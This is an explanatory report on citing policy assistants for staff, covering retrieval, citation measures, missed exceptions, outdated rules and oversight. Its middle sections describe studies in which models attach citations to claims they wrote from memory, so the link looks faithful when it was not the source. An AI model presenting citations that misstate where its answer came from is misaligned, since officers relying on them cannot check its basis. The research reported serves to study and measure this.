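# Policy assistants for staff that cite their sources: when an answer becomes the basis for a decision, and what that means for oversight

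## What is a policy assistant for staff, and how does it produce a cited answer?

A policy assistant is software that answers staff questions about their organisation's rules, policies or guidance. A human resources (HR) officer might ask how much notice a part-timer has to give, or a benefits caseworker might ask which documents prove an address. The assistant first searches the document set, a collection of manuals, circulars and guidance notes that the organisation has chosen for it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing word by word, then writes an answer from the search results. The answer comes with citations, usually numbers or links that point to where the rule should appear in the documents.

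Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) dates it to 2020, when Meta AI introduced it, and describes it as a combination of two memories. One is what the model learnt in training, which is fixed in its numerical settings. The other is text that the system fetches when a question comes in. A leave manual belongs in the second, because it was probably never in the training data and the employer can amend it without retraining the model. Most of the research concerns other material. Of the 128 much-cited studies in the review, 43% dealt with knowledge-intensive tasks or open-domain question answering (roughly, general-knowledge questions answered from something like an encyclopedia), and only one dealt with legal question answering. Staff manuals are probably harder for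 these systems to handle because they contain exceptions and amendments.

The assistant takes over work that staff used to do by searching the intranet by keyword, asking a colleague or writing to a policy helpdesk. Search returned documents that staff had to read themselves, while a colleague or helpdesk gave an answer, often after asking a question first, and staff could go back to them if it turned out wrong. Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, lists lower help-desk demand among the gains from letting new employees look up policies, IT procedures and benefits through a chatbot at the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that buys and runs shared services for the rest of the federal government. The employment law firm Littler, in *Considerations When Using AI to Draft and Review Employee Handbooks and Policies*, reports that many HR professionals already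 put workplace compliance questions to general-purpose AI tools, which do not search the employer's own documents unless someone uploads them. An assistant tied to the employer's manual looks like an improvement on those tools.

A policy assistant answers a member of staff, who can open the manual and usually knows something about the rules, whereas a public chatbot on an agency's website answers customers or citizens directly. A policy assistant also differs from a system that decides cases, because it produces a statement about a rule rather than taking in the facts of a case and producing a refusal, a payment or a risk score. In practice the distinction is less clear. Whitman places the staff chatbot in one tier of GSA's AI uses and high-impact systems, such as face matching for the government's login service, in another. Between them he places "co-pilots" that compile regulatory references,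 validate inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. These are in effect policy assistants that also make recommendations.

The same software can also do different jobs, so it makes more sense to sort uses than tools. StateChat, the State Department's in-house chatbot, answers questions about the department's rules. Reuters, in *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025), described a plan to have it also pick the foreign service officers who sit on promotion panels. A department spokesperson told Reuters that AI would not do the panels' evaluations.

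### A fictional case: parental leave

Suppose an employer's document set contains these three rules:

- Section 4.2 of the staff manual grants paid parental leave after 12 months' service.
- Under section 4.7 of the same manual, earlier service counts only if the break between contracts was 30 days or less.
- A circular lowers the threshold to 6 months for births from 1 April 2026.

An HR officer asks the policy assistant whether an employee qualifies for paid parental leave. The employee worked for 8 months, left, returned after a 45-day break and has now worked for another 7 months. The assistant answers "yes, 15 months" and cites section 4.2.

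The officer can consult the answer, using it to find the relevant rules in the manual and then reading and applying them herself. Or she can act on the answer, telling payroll to grant the leave with the assistant's answer as her justification. US federal rules, which also govern how agencies report such tools, use the term "principal basis" for an AI output that in fact supplies the justification for a decision or action.

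When an officer verifies an answer before using it, she carries out a reader's check. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that such a check would have exposed. By this definition, an officer who accepts a correct answer without checking it has taken a risk but has not over-relied. Her employer is separately responsible for supervisory oversight, which means monitoring how staff use the assistant and what errors it makes across many cases. A reader's check can stop one wrong answer, but someone has to look across cases to notice that the assistant has given the same wrong answer to forty officers.

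### From the manual to a ranked list of passages

Cheerla (2025), in *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal Data*, describes from end to end a RAG system for company documents, mostly public HR policies. The system does much of its processing before anyone asks a question.

First, software extracts the text from the files and splits it into passages, which range from a sentence to about a page. Short passages make the search more precise, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Cheerla's splitter cuts passages of 2,000 characters that overlap by 500, so a sentence at a boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them. The exact size is unclear because the same preprint elsewhere gives it as 700 characters, or 700 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but Cheerla found that size made little difference.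 Each table row becomes a separate entry and keeps its column headings. In the parental-leave manual, sections 4.2 and 4.7 may end up in one passage or two, depending on how much text lies between them. The circular is a separate file, so it has its own passages.

Next, the system indexes each passage twice. The keyword index works much like the index of a book. A standard formula called BM25 scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the passage's length. This works well for exact terms, such as a form number or "section 4.7", but poorly for paraphrase. For example, the query "time off for a new baby" shares no useful words with a passage headed "parental leave".

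The second index exists to close that gap. A small neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places the text as a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question comes in, the same network turns it into an embedding too, and the system looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *q* for the question and *p* for the passage:

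$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors for "new baby" and "parental leave" are close together, but the vectors for two leave rules that differ only in a single number may be close too.

A filter then removes passages that the person asking has no right to open. The system needs labels on every passage to do this, such as the department it belongs to and how confidential it is. Cheerla only simulated these labels, so the preprint doesn't show that filtering by permission works on a real company's files. Suppliers do sell it as a feature. Zellis, a British payroll and HR software company, promises answers that respect each user's existing permissions in Onrec's *Zellis launches Zellis Intelligent Assistant Available Through Microsoft Copilot* (2026). With such a filter, two employees who type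 the same question can get different answers because the assistant searched different documents for them.

What remains needs an order. Cheerla adds the two scores with fixed weights, which came from trial and error:

$$\text{combined score} = 0.6 \times \text{embedding score} + 0.4 \times \text{keyword score}$$

In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, one passage scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.2 for keywords, which gives a combined score of 0.62. A second passage scores 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.66, so it ranks higher even though its meaning seems further from the question. A slower model, called a reranker, then reads each of the leading passages together with the question and scores how well they fit. Embeddings can't do this because the system computed them for the passages before it had the question. Only the top few passages go on to the language model.

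Cheerla reports that 90% of the top five passages were relevant, up from 75% with a simpler system that used embeddings alone. The share of all relevant passages that reached the top five rose from 74% to 87%, so even the better system left out about one in eight. These are one author's results on one collection, and the comparison includes a retrieval score for a language model with no retrieval step, which is hard to interpret. The improvement is plausible, but the percentages may not carry over to another employer's manual.

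### Writing the answer and attaching the citations

The system now combines the question, the selected passages and a set of instructions into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. Cheerla instructs the model to answer strictly from the sources, use bullet points, cite the source documents and add a summary when the answer is longer than three sentences. The system can rephrase vague questions, so the prompt may not contain the officer's exact wording. A thumbs-down on an answer triggers a new search with an expanded query.

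The model then writes the answer one word or fragment at a time. What it learned in training, including anything about parental leave at other employers, can still influence the answer throughout. Instructing it to stick to the sources makes departures from them less likely but cannot rule them out. Brown and colleagues faced this risk when they used a RAG tool to help extract data from the studies in their review. They warned that such a tool can generate information that does not exist and that the passages it retrieves may not contain the key data, and they checked their entries against the original articles.

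Citations can get into the answer in two ways. In the first, the model writes them while generating the answer. The prompt puts a label before each passage, such as "source 2" for section 4.2, and the model writes "source 2" after a sentence. The interface then turns that label into a link. The model generates the label word by word, as it does the rest of the sentence. Software can easily check that source 2 exists, but this check doesn't cover the source's contents.

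In the other method, the model writes its answer first and software adds citations afterwards. The software compares each sentence with the passages, either by measuring similarity or by using a second model to judge whether a passage supports the sentence, and attaches the best match. This guarantees that the cited passage is real and somewhat resembles the claim, but the passage may not prove the claim or be where the model got it. The HR officer sees the same link to section 4.2 whichever method produced it.

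The system generates its citations, so a citation can be wrong even when the document it points to is genuine. How often this happens varies a lot between systems. A citation may fail to support the claim, meaning that the cited text neither states nor entails it, or it may be unfaithful, meaning that the model did not draw the claim from that text. A citation can support a claim without being faithful. Suppose the model learned in training that part-timers usually earn leave in proportion to their hours and writes that down, and the matching software then finds the same rule in the manual. This does the reader no harm until the employer changes the rule and the model keeps giving the version it learned in training.

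Cheerla uses "faithfulness" more loosely, to mean how accurately the whole answer reflects the retrieved text. Raters gave the full system 4.6 out of 5 for faithfulness and the simpler one 3.0. None of the preprint's six measures applies to individual citations, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that each link leads to the right rule.

When a policy assistant cites section 4.2 for a sentence about parental leave, no mechanical link ties the sentence to the section. There is such a link in the chatbot that the US Office of Personnel Management opened to the public in October 2026, which answers questions about federal workforce statistics. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data*, a language model translates the question into a database query, the query runs, and the user can open a menu that shows the exact query. The query may be the wrong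 one for the question, but it did produce the figure, so anyone who can read it can check what was counted.

### Where such assistants run in 2026

The best-documented examples come from the US federal government, and most are general chatbots that staff can use to look up policy, among other things. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free suite for federal agencies to try chat, code generation and document summaries. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA's deputy administrator said he wanted to add 60 more by the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026). In October 2026 GSA was converting USAi to a paid service and handling purchasing and testing for its customers, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). The agencies counted may include some that use USAi for code and never to look up policy.

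The State Department's FAMsearch is closer to a policy assistant in the strict sense. It answers questions using the Foreign Affairs Manual and Handbook, the department's rulebook. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that FAMsearch used to have its own tab and now runs in the background of StateChat. A diplomat who has just had help with a draft can therefore ask about a rule in the same window.

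StateChat grew from 150 testers to 8,000 during a five-month beta, then from 12,000 users to 23,000 in its first quarter of live operation, and had more than 62,000 by June 2026. In *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project, also reports 62,000 users, out of a workforce of 80,000, and 98% adoption across global posts. Since 62,000 is about 78% of 80,000, the 98% presumably measures something other than the share of employees who use StateChat.

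Users seem to like it. When the department surveyed staff in August and September 2025, 90% of regular users reported saving time, on average 1.6 hours per week per task. But staff chose whether to respond, and the department cautioned against drawing statistical inferences from the 2,706 usable responses. The reported savings cover drafting and summarising as well as questions about rules. Smith notes that regular users who saved no time gave the time spent verifying outputs as one reason.

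The Energy Department also runs an internal chatbot, within a platform called Joulix, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). In June 2026, the US military's Chief Digital and AI Office moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to the department-wide platform GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). The office says GenAI.mil has over 1.6 million users, but that figure covers every use of the platform. It describes GAMECHANGER as a search engine and analysis tool, which may or may not include written answers with citations.

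There is less evidence from outside the United States. The British Home Office has tried a policy search tool with asylum caseworkers, and for private employers the evidence comes mainly from vendors. Zellis announced in September 2026 that its assistant for employers in the UK and Ireland was available inside Microsoft Copilot, so staff can ask it questions from Teams or Outlook. The sample questions that Onrec reprints include why an employee's take-home pay changed this month and which departments have outstanding right-to-work checks. To answer either, the assistant needs the records of particular people as well as the rules, so its answer is already about a specific case.

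## How often do the citations support the answer?

The two usual measures of how often citations support an answer come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. User numbers and reported time savings don't measure this support.

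Suppose a policy assistant answers a question about parental leave with five claims and six links. One claim has two links, one to the right rule and one to an irrelevant page on sick leave. Three claims have a single link each, and all of these lead to the right rule. The last claim is that the employee has to apply eight weeks ahead, and its link leads to a section that mentions no deadline. So the citations support four of the five claims, and four of the six citations support their claim:

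$$\text{recall} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

For the HR officer, low recall is the more serious problem. The assistant may have made up the eight-week deadline, and she could pass it on to the employee, whereas the link to the sick-leave page only wastes a minute of her time. Precision is still worth measuring because an assistant could reach perfect recall by citing the whole manual after every sentence. Some studies combine the two by taking their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.73 here.

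Many citations support only part of a claim. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, cites a fact-checking result in which the evidence partially supported 62.4% of claims. Liu and colleagues count a claim towards recall only if its citations together support all of it. They count two citations that each support half of a claim towards precision if no single citation supports the whole claim.

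The result also depends on who judges. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering model, compared physicians with GPT-5.5 as judges of 300 cited claims and found that they agreed on 91%. The disagreements were mostly over claims that follow from the source in one step of inference, which the physicians accepted 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 68%. Applying staff rules often requires such a step. For example, section 4.7 of the fictional manual counts earlier service only if the break was 30 days or less, and it doesn't mention 45 days. A strict judge could therefore mark the claim "service before a 45-day break doesn't count" as unsupported, though most people would accept it.

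### Claims that the model wrote from memory

Recall and precision measure whether the cited documents support an answer's claims, so an answer can score well on both even if the model wrote those claims from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) count a citation as faithful only if the model used the document and the document supports the statement. They note that most evaluations test for support but not for whether the model used the document.

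A model asked for the capital of Germany will probably answer "Berlin" whatever passages are in the prompt. When it then adds a citation, it may pick a passage that matches its answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. If the passage states that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct and looks the same as a faithful one. But the model might instead pick a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and the citation would then be wrong as well as unfaithful.

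To look for this, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's model built for RAG, on real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them without context into other documents and asked the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but had not been cited before.

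Later work, such as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), quotes the 57% as an upper figure for the share of RAG citations that are post-rationalised. The figure comes from one model and planted text, so it is not an everyday error rate. A model that cites a relevant document containing the right phrase may have used that document.

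Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, got closer to an everyday rate by changing facts instead of pasting in phrases. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory, and within one model family the rate mostly rose with model size. The rate also depended on how far the date was moved. For one model, it rose from 4.6% for a shift of 2 to 5 years to 16.3% for a shift of more than a century.

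In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a missing citation does little to identify a claim from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how one model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) produces citations internally. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, that model chose its citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with writing the answer.

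When a second model checked whether the citations supported the claims, it did no better than chance at identifying the claims that the answering model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the answering model choosing citations that agree with its claims. But they had edited the claimed value out of every passage, so a careful check should have caught the mismatch. The checker apparently missed wrong dates, and wrong dates and thresholds are the errors an employer would most want it to catch.

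It's hard to say how much of this applies to a staff manual. The test questions were about facts that appear many times in training data, and a model can't recall a leave rule that wasn't in that data. Memory is probably a bigger risk where the employer's rule differs from common practice, because the model has then learnt a plausible alternative. Encouragingly, in about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the passage's value, added the one from its training and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong.

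### Bloomberg's test on its own staff

Bloomberg, the financial data company, has published unusually detailed evidence on a workplace assistant. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe a month-long pilot of an ordinary RAG assistant with 55 users in roles such as operations, legal, compliance and support. The assistant searched wikis, policy manuals and product documentation and handled about 4,000 queries, some of them about internal policy. Users liked how fluent and relevant the answers were but frequently ran into three faults:

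- **Invalid links.** The model wrote a plausible web address that was not among the retrieved documents.
- **Citation drift.** The cited document was real but didn't contain the text behind the claim.
- **Text that is hard to locate.** The document was the right one, but users struggled to find the passage in it.

The repair, EvidenT, adds a check before the model writes its answer. The model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and notes the address of each. Ordinary software then compares every passage *p* with the document *d* at that address by counting runs of five consecutive words:

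$$\text{overlap}(p,d) = \frac{\text{five-word runs in } p \text{ that also occur in } d}{\text{all five-word runs in } p}$$

If the overlap is above 0.7, the passage stays. If it is lower but above zero, the software cuts the passage to the part that matches. If there is no overlap, it searches the other retrieved documents, corrects the address if it finds the text there and otherwise drops the passage. The model then writes the answer from only the remaining passages, and the interface highlights the cited text in the document. This adds about two seconds to an average response time of ten.

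The threshold lets some errors through. A passage of 24 words contains 20 five-word runs, and one changed word in the middle breaks five of them. The overlap is then 0.75, so the passage would pass even if the model had miscopied "12 months" as "6 months". The software checks only the extracted passages, not the final answer, so the model could also misstate a rule when it rewrites them.

Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 queries from the pilot, using two open models from Meta with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared it with two prompts that request citations without checking them, one of which requires a citation after every sentence.

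| Method | Cites an expert-chosen document (8B) | Cites an expert-chosen document (70B) | Answers with an invalid link (8B) | Answers with an invalid link (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for citations | 52% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
| Prompt demanding one per sentence | 47% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large for both models. The paper's headline average gain of 29% fits only the 70B model, which had relative gains of 27% and 31% over the two prompts. The 8B model had relative gains of 48% and 64%. Requiring a citation after every sentence backfired with the 8B model, which then put an invalid link in more than half of its answers.

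The 0% means only that every cited address belonged to a retrieved document. The drift figures are more informative. Even when told to copy word for word, the smaller model attached the wrong address in 24% of cases and the larger one in 13.5%, and the software had to correct those addresses.

Experts picked one or more documents that were sufficient to answer each question. Groundedness, as the paper uses the term, is the share of answers in the table that cite at least one of those documents. It doesn't measure whether the answer was right. If the experts had chosen the staff manual, "yes, 15 months" with a link to section 4.2 would count as grounded. The measure can also be too harsh, because the experts didn't list every suitable document. An answer that cites only a suitable document they left out scores zero.

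Bloomberg later ran EvidenT for five months with more than 200 staff. Thumbs-up feedback was 28% better in relative terms than with the earlier assistant, and 90% of users kept using it. Kabra and colleagues caution that retrieval quality and interface design also affect these figures. Staff seem to find a relevant document more often with EvidenT and to value that, but Bloomberg has no figure for how many of the answers were correct.

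### What has changed since 2023

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people check how four AI search engines answered 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

Suppliers of legal research tools advertised RAG as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 but far more often than advertised. The figure includes wrong answers as well as answers that their sources don't support, so it isn't a pure citation error rate.

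Since then, models have become very good at quoting. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions on four American clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Eleven of the models attached a genuine quote to more than 90% of their claims. Clinical guidelines resemble a staff manual more than most test material does, because both consist of recommendations with conditions.

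The quotes often supported only part of the claim, though. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% were fully supported. The figure for full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. Few quotes were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. When a claim lacked full support, the model had usually added a detail that wasn't in the quote. In one case, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin didn't include a week. Less often, models overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too wide a group of patients.

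Opus 5's 37.1% isn't directly comparable with the higher figure for a search engine from 2023, because Zhang and colleagues judged each claim against the quote alone, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed the whole web page. When Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing evidence in everything the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1% for Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4. So most of the claims had a basis in the guidelines, but a reader couldn't have confirmed that from the quotes alone. The test conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had generated every question from a section of the guidelines.

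A language model did the scoring in that study, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators, both co-authors. But at Bloomberg, a model's judgments of whether passages were relevant correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.3). Automated scores may therefore be less reliable on specialised internal documents.

Published rates also differ because researchers count different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A response lacks full support if even one of its statements is unsupported, so the rate for responses can be much higher than the rate for statements. For example, if answers contain five statements, each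 with an independent 90% chance of being supported, about 59% of the answers will be fully supported. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a count by Xu and colleagues in which about 11% of 98,020 claims had insufficient support.

Law shows less sign of progress. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that citation hallucination rates did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. A policy assistant with a fixed document set should invent fewer sources than a general chatbot, since software can reject any citation to a document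 outside the set.

AI checks legal citations only moderately well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false, if both figures cover the same set of errors. It is hard to tell whether the commercial tools have improved since Magesh and Surani tested them. Evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026).

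*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) measured models' answers about workplace documents, but not their citations. It used 907 questions about 2,341 documents from a reconstructed company. Even when given the right documents, the models left unanswered 12.6% of simple look-up questions and 30.4% of questions that depended on relations within the organisation that the documents only implied. Better search would not fix these failures.

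### Support and the rule that governs the case

An assistant with perfect recall and precision could still cite a rule that doesn't govern the case. Section 4.2 fully supports the claim that staff get paid parental leave after 12 months' service, even when an exception or a newer circular governs the employee's case. The officer can therefore get an answer that scores 1.0 on both measures but is wrong for the employee she is asking about.

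*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether a cited authority fits the jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural stage and status of the source. For a staff manual, evaluators would check which employees a rule covers, whether it was in force on the relevant date and whether it is binding policy or only guidance. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) similarly criticises research on AI search because the usual measures compare the answer with its source but don't test whether the source suits the question.

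Researchers can measure some of this. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), a benchmark for questions about medicines, scores the authority of the cited source separately, so a citation to a drug's official label can score differently from one to a database that compiles labels. An employer could similarly have its policy specialists mark the governing provision, with any exceptions, for a set of test questions. This would take more work than picking a relevant document, as Bloomberg's experts did, because the specialists would have to decide the right answer to each question and review it whenever a rule changed.

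## How can an answer be wrong when the cited passage is real?

An employee's right to parental leave depends on several provisions. In the fictional case, the assistant applied only section 4.2, added the two periods of employment, 8 and 7 months, and answered "yes, 15 months". But section 4.7 excludes the first 8 months because of the 45-day break. The remaining 7 months are too few under the manual but enough under the circular, which covers births from 1 April 2026.

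| Rules applied | Service that counts | Threshold | Paid leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 alone | 15 months | 12 months | Yes |
| Sections 4.2 and 4.7 | 7 months | 12 months | No |
| Both sections and the circular, birth before 1 April 2026 | 7 months | 12 months | No |
| Both sections and the circular, birth from 1 April 2026 | 7 months | 6 months | Yes |

If the HR officer opens the link, she finds the 12-month rule in section 4.2 and can confirm the addition. Everything on the page is correct, but she would have to read on to section 4.7 to discover the mistake, and she wouldn't find the circular unless she knew or suspected that it existed. Her question also left out the date of birth, which anyone would need to answer yes or no.

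For a birth in May 2026, the assistant's "yes" happens to be right. If the employee had been back for 5 months instead of 7, the same reasoning would have produced "yes, 13 months", but the correct answer would have been no under either threshold. An employer that checks only the yes or no would count the May case as a success. The figure of 15 months could also end up in the employee's file, where someone might rely on it for another entitlement.

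### Exceptions and definitions in other passages

Section 4.7, on breaks between contracts, may never mention parental leave, so search can rank it well below section 4.2. The exception can also be separated from its rule even when the two are adjacent, because splitting text at a fixed length often breaks up the context in policies and manuals, as Cheerla notes.

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) measures how often a search finds everything an answer needs. The test used 231 questions developed from an official list of frequently asked questions. The search covered 12 Korean documents, from statutes to a practitioners' manual, most of them on publicly funded research. Each question had a fixed set of all the articles that govern its answer, and a search passed only if its top ten results contained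 the whole set.

Ordinary embedding search passed on 85.4% of the questions that a single article could answer. On the hardest group, which combined a condition with a further complication such as a rule in another document, it passed on 3 of 57 (5.3%). Ju and Lee's own system, which follows the citations from one document to another, passed on 6 of the 57.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary staff manual. Fixed rules determined which articles each question needed, and they sometimes added parallel provisions for other types of institution, which an official might not have needed. The embedding model was also small. On questions about US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, the same search found 90% of the relevant material. An employer whose manual keeps each exception next to its rule should therefore have less trouble than one whose rules are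 spread across a manual, annexes and circulars.

Definitions cause a similar error. Suppose section 1.3 of the manual defined "service" to exclude unpaid leave, and the employee had taken two months of it since returning. Only five months would then count, which is too few even under the circular. A cross-reference shows readers where to look, but "service" in section 4.2 looks like an ordinary word. *BifrostRAG* (2025), a study of US construction safety rules, treats both shared terms and explicit references as links between provisions. Ju and Lee recorded which article defines which term, but their search follows only citations.

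Tests may understate how often search misses exceptions. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for finding legal passages that depend on one another, reports difficulty generating questions from cross-references that introduce an exception.

A model can also be given the exception and misapply it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models complete rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When they ran the seven failed cases ten times each, the model got all 70 runs wrong, each time rejecting someone who qualified. A prompt that warned about the problem cut these false rejections from seven to four but led the model to accept 20 applicants who didn't qualify.

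By April the error rate on these cases had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, under the same model name and without any announcement. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative, so they have an interest in finding such failures. But in their own replication, most of the failures had disappeared within weeks. This change also means that an employer's test results can go out of date even if nobody has changed the manual or the assistant's settings.

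Other tests found fewer errors, or errors in the opposite direction. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models missed a documented professional exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on content-moderation policies. Exceptions became the main source of error once rules interacted, and a common mistake was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit. Models seem to apply an exception correctly most of the time when they are given its text. For the HR officer, the greater risk is probably that the model never receives section 4.7.

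### Old versions and conflicting documents

An amendment often changes a single number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Searching by meaning doesn't show which of the two is in force.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested this on software documentation. On 20 questions about a particular version, an ordinary RAG system was right 55% of the time. The paper's system, which labels every passage with its version and searches only the right version, answered all 20 correctly. The test was small, and the questions named the version. An officer who asks about parental leave names no version and may not even give the child's date of birth.

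Always using the newest rule doesn't solve this, because the version that governs a case is generally the one in force when the relevant events took place (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026). If the officer receives a late application in October 2026 for a birth on 20 March, she still has to apply the 12-month threshold. An employer that deletes the old rule from its document set will get wrong answers about such cases.

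*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Some answers applied rules that the legislature had since replaced, and others applied a newer provision although an older one governed the facts. Results improved substantially when the system extracted the date of the facts from the question and searched only the law in force on that date. Web search helped less reliably and tended to favour newer law.

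The circular is also difficult to apply because it doesn't replace section 4.2. The manual still contains the words "12 months", so the reader or the model has to combine the two texts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which language models rewrote statutes from amendment instructions. They got 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments exactly right. The same paper cites evidence that retrieving outdated documents can make models abandon correct answers. Stating when the old text stops applying helped the larger models.

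Dates can't settle every conflict either. Suppose the HR team wrote an intranet page in June 2026 that still gives 12 months for all births. The page is newer than the circular but has less authority, and a reader couldn't tell that from its text. Ju and Lee gave each of their documents one of five levels of authority, and their system gives passages from the practitioners' manual a lower score. An employer would have to draw up its own ranking and decide, among other things, whether a circular overrides the manual.

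Without a ranking of the sources, the safest response is to report the conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in every task that contained one and declined to answer. Many other models relied on a single source. If an assistant cites only the intranet page, the officer cannot tell from the answer that a circular contradicts it.

### The right rule for the wrong country

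A cited passage can be current and complete but apply to different staff from those the question is about. The sentence that limits a chapter to senior grades or to staff in Scotland usually comes at the start, and the software that splits the document into passages may separate it from the rules it limits. Filtering by the user's access permissions doesn't prevent this, because an HR officer is allowed to read the rules for every grade and region.

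Errors of this kind are prominent in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, a March 2026 study by Mathur, Rittner and colleagues. They built a RAG system on 947 laws, standards and guidelines about AI, which specialists had already divided into 7,893 segments. More than half of the documents came from the US Congress. They trained the search model on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, and a writing model with 7 billion parameters on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then asked 300 questions based on expert commentary and scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1.

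| System | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model without retrieval | 0.581 |
| Original search, original writing model | 0.605 |
| Trained search, original writing model | 0.580 |
| Original search, trained writing model | 0.601 |
| Trained search, trained writing model | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without web search | 0.777 |

The version with both improvements did worst, even though the search had improved by one common measure. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always relevant and 0.5 if the first relevant result is always second, rose from 0.64 to 0.75 in the best variant. Mathur and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lead mainly to its size and more sophisticated training.

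They attribute the lack of improvement to the errors they found. Some questions concerned documents that were not in the collection. For a question about the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the search returned earlier years' acts, which the model sometimes presented as the 2026 act. A question about the public sector in South Korea returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model described their contents as South Korean policy. A search for Virginia returned a bill from West Virginia. Other questions included conditions that the search ignored, such as a request to leave out major governmental bodies.

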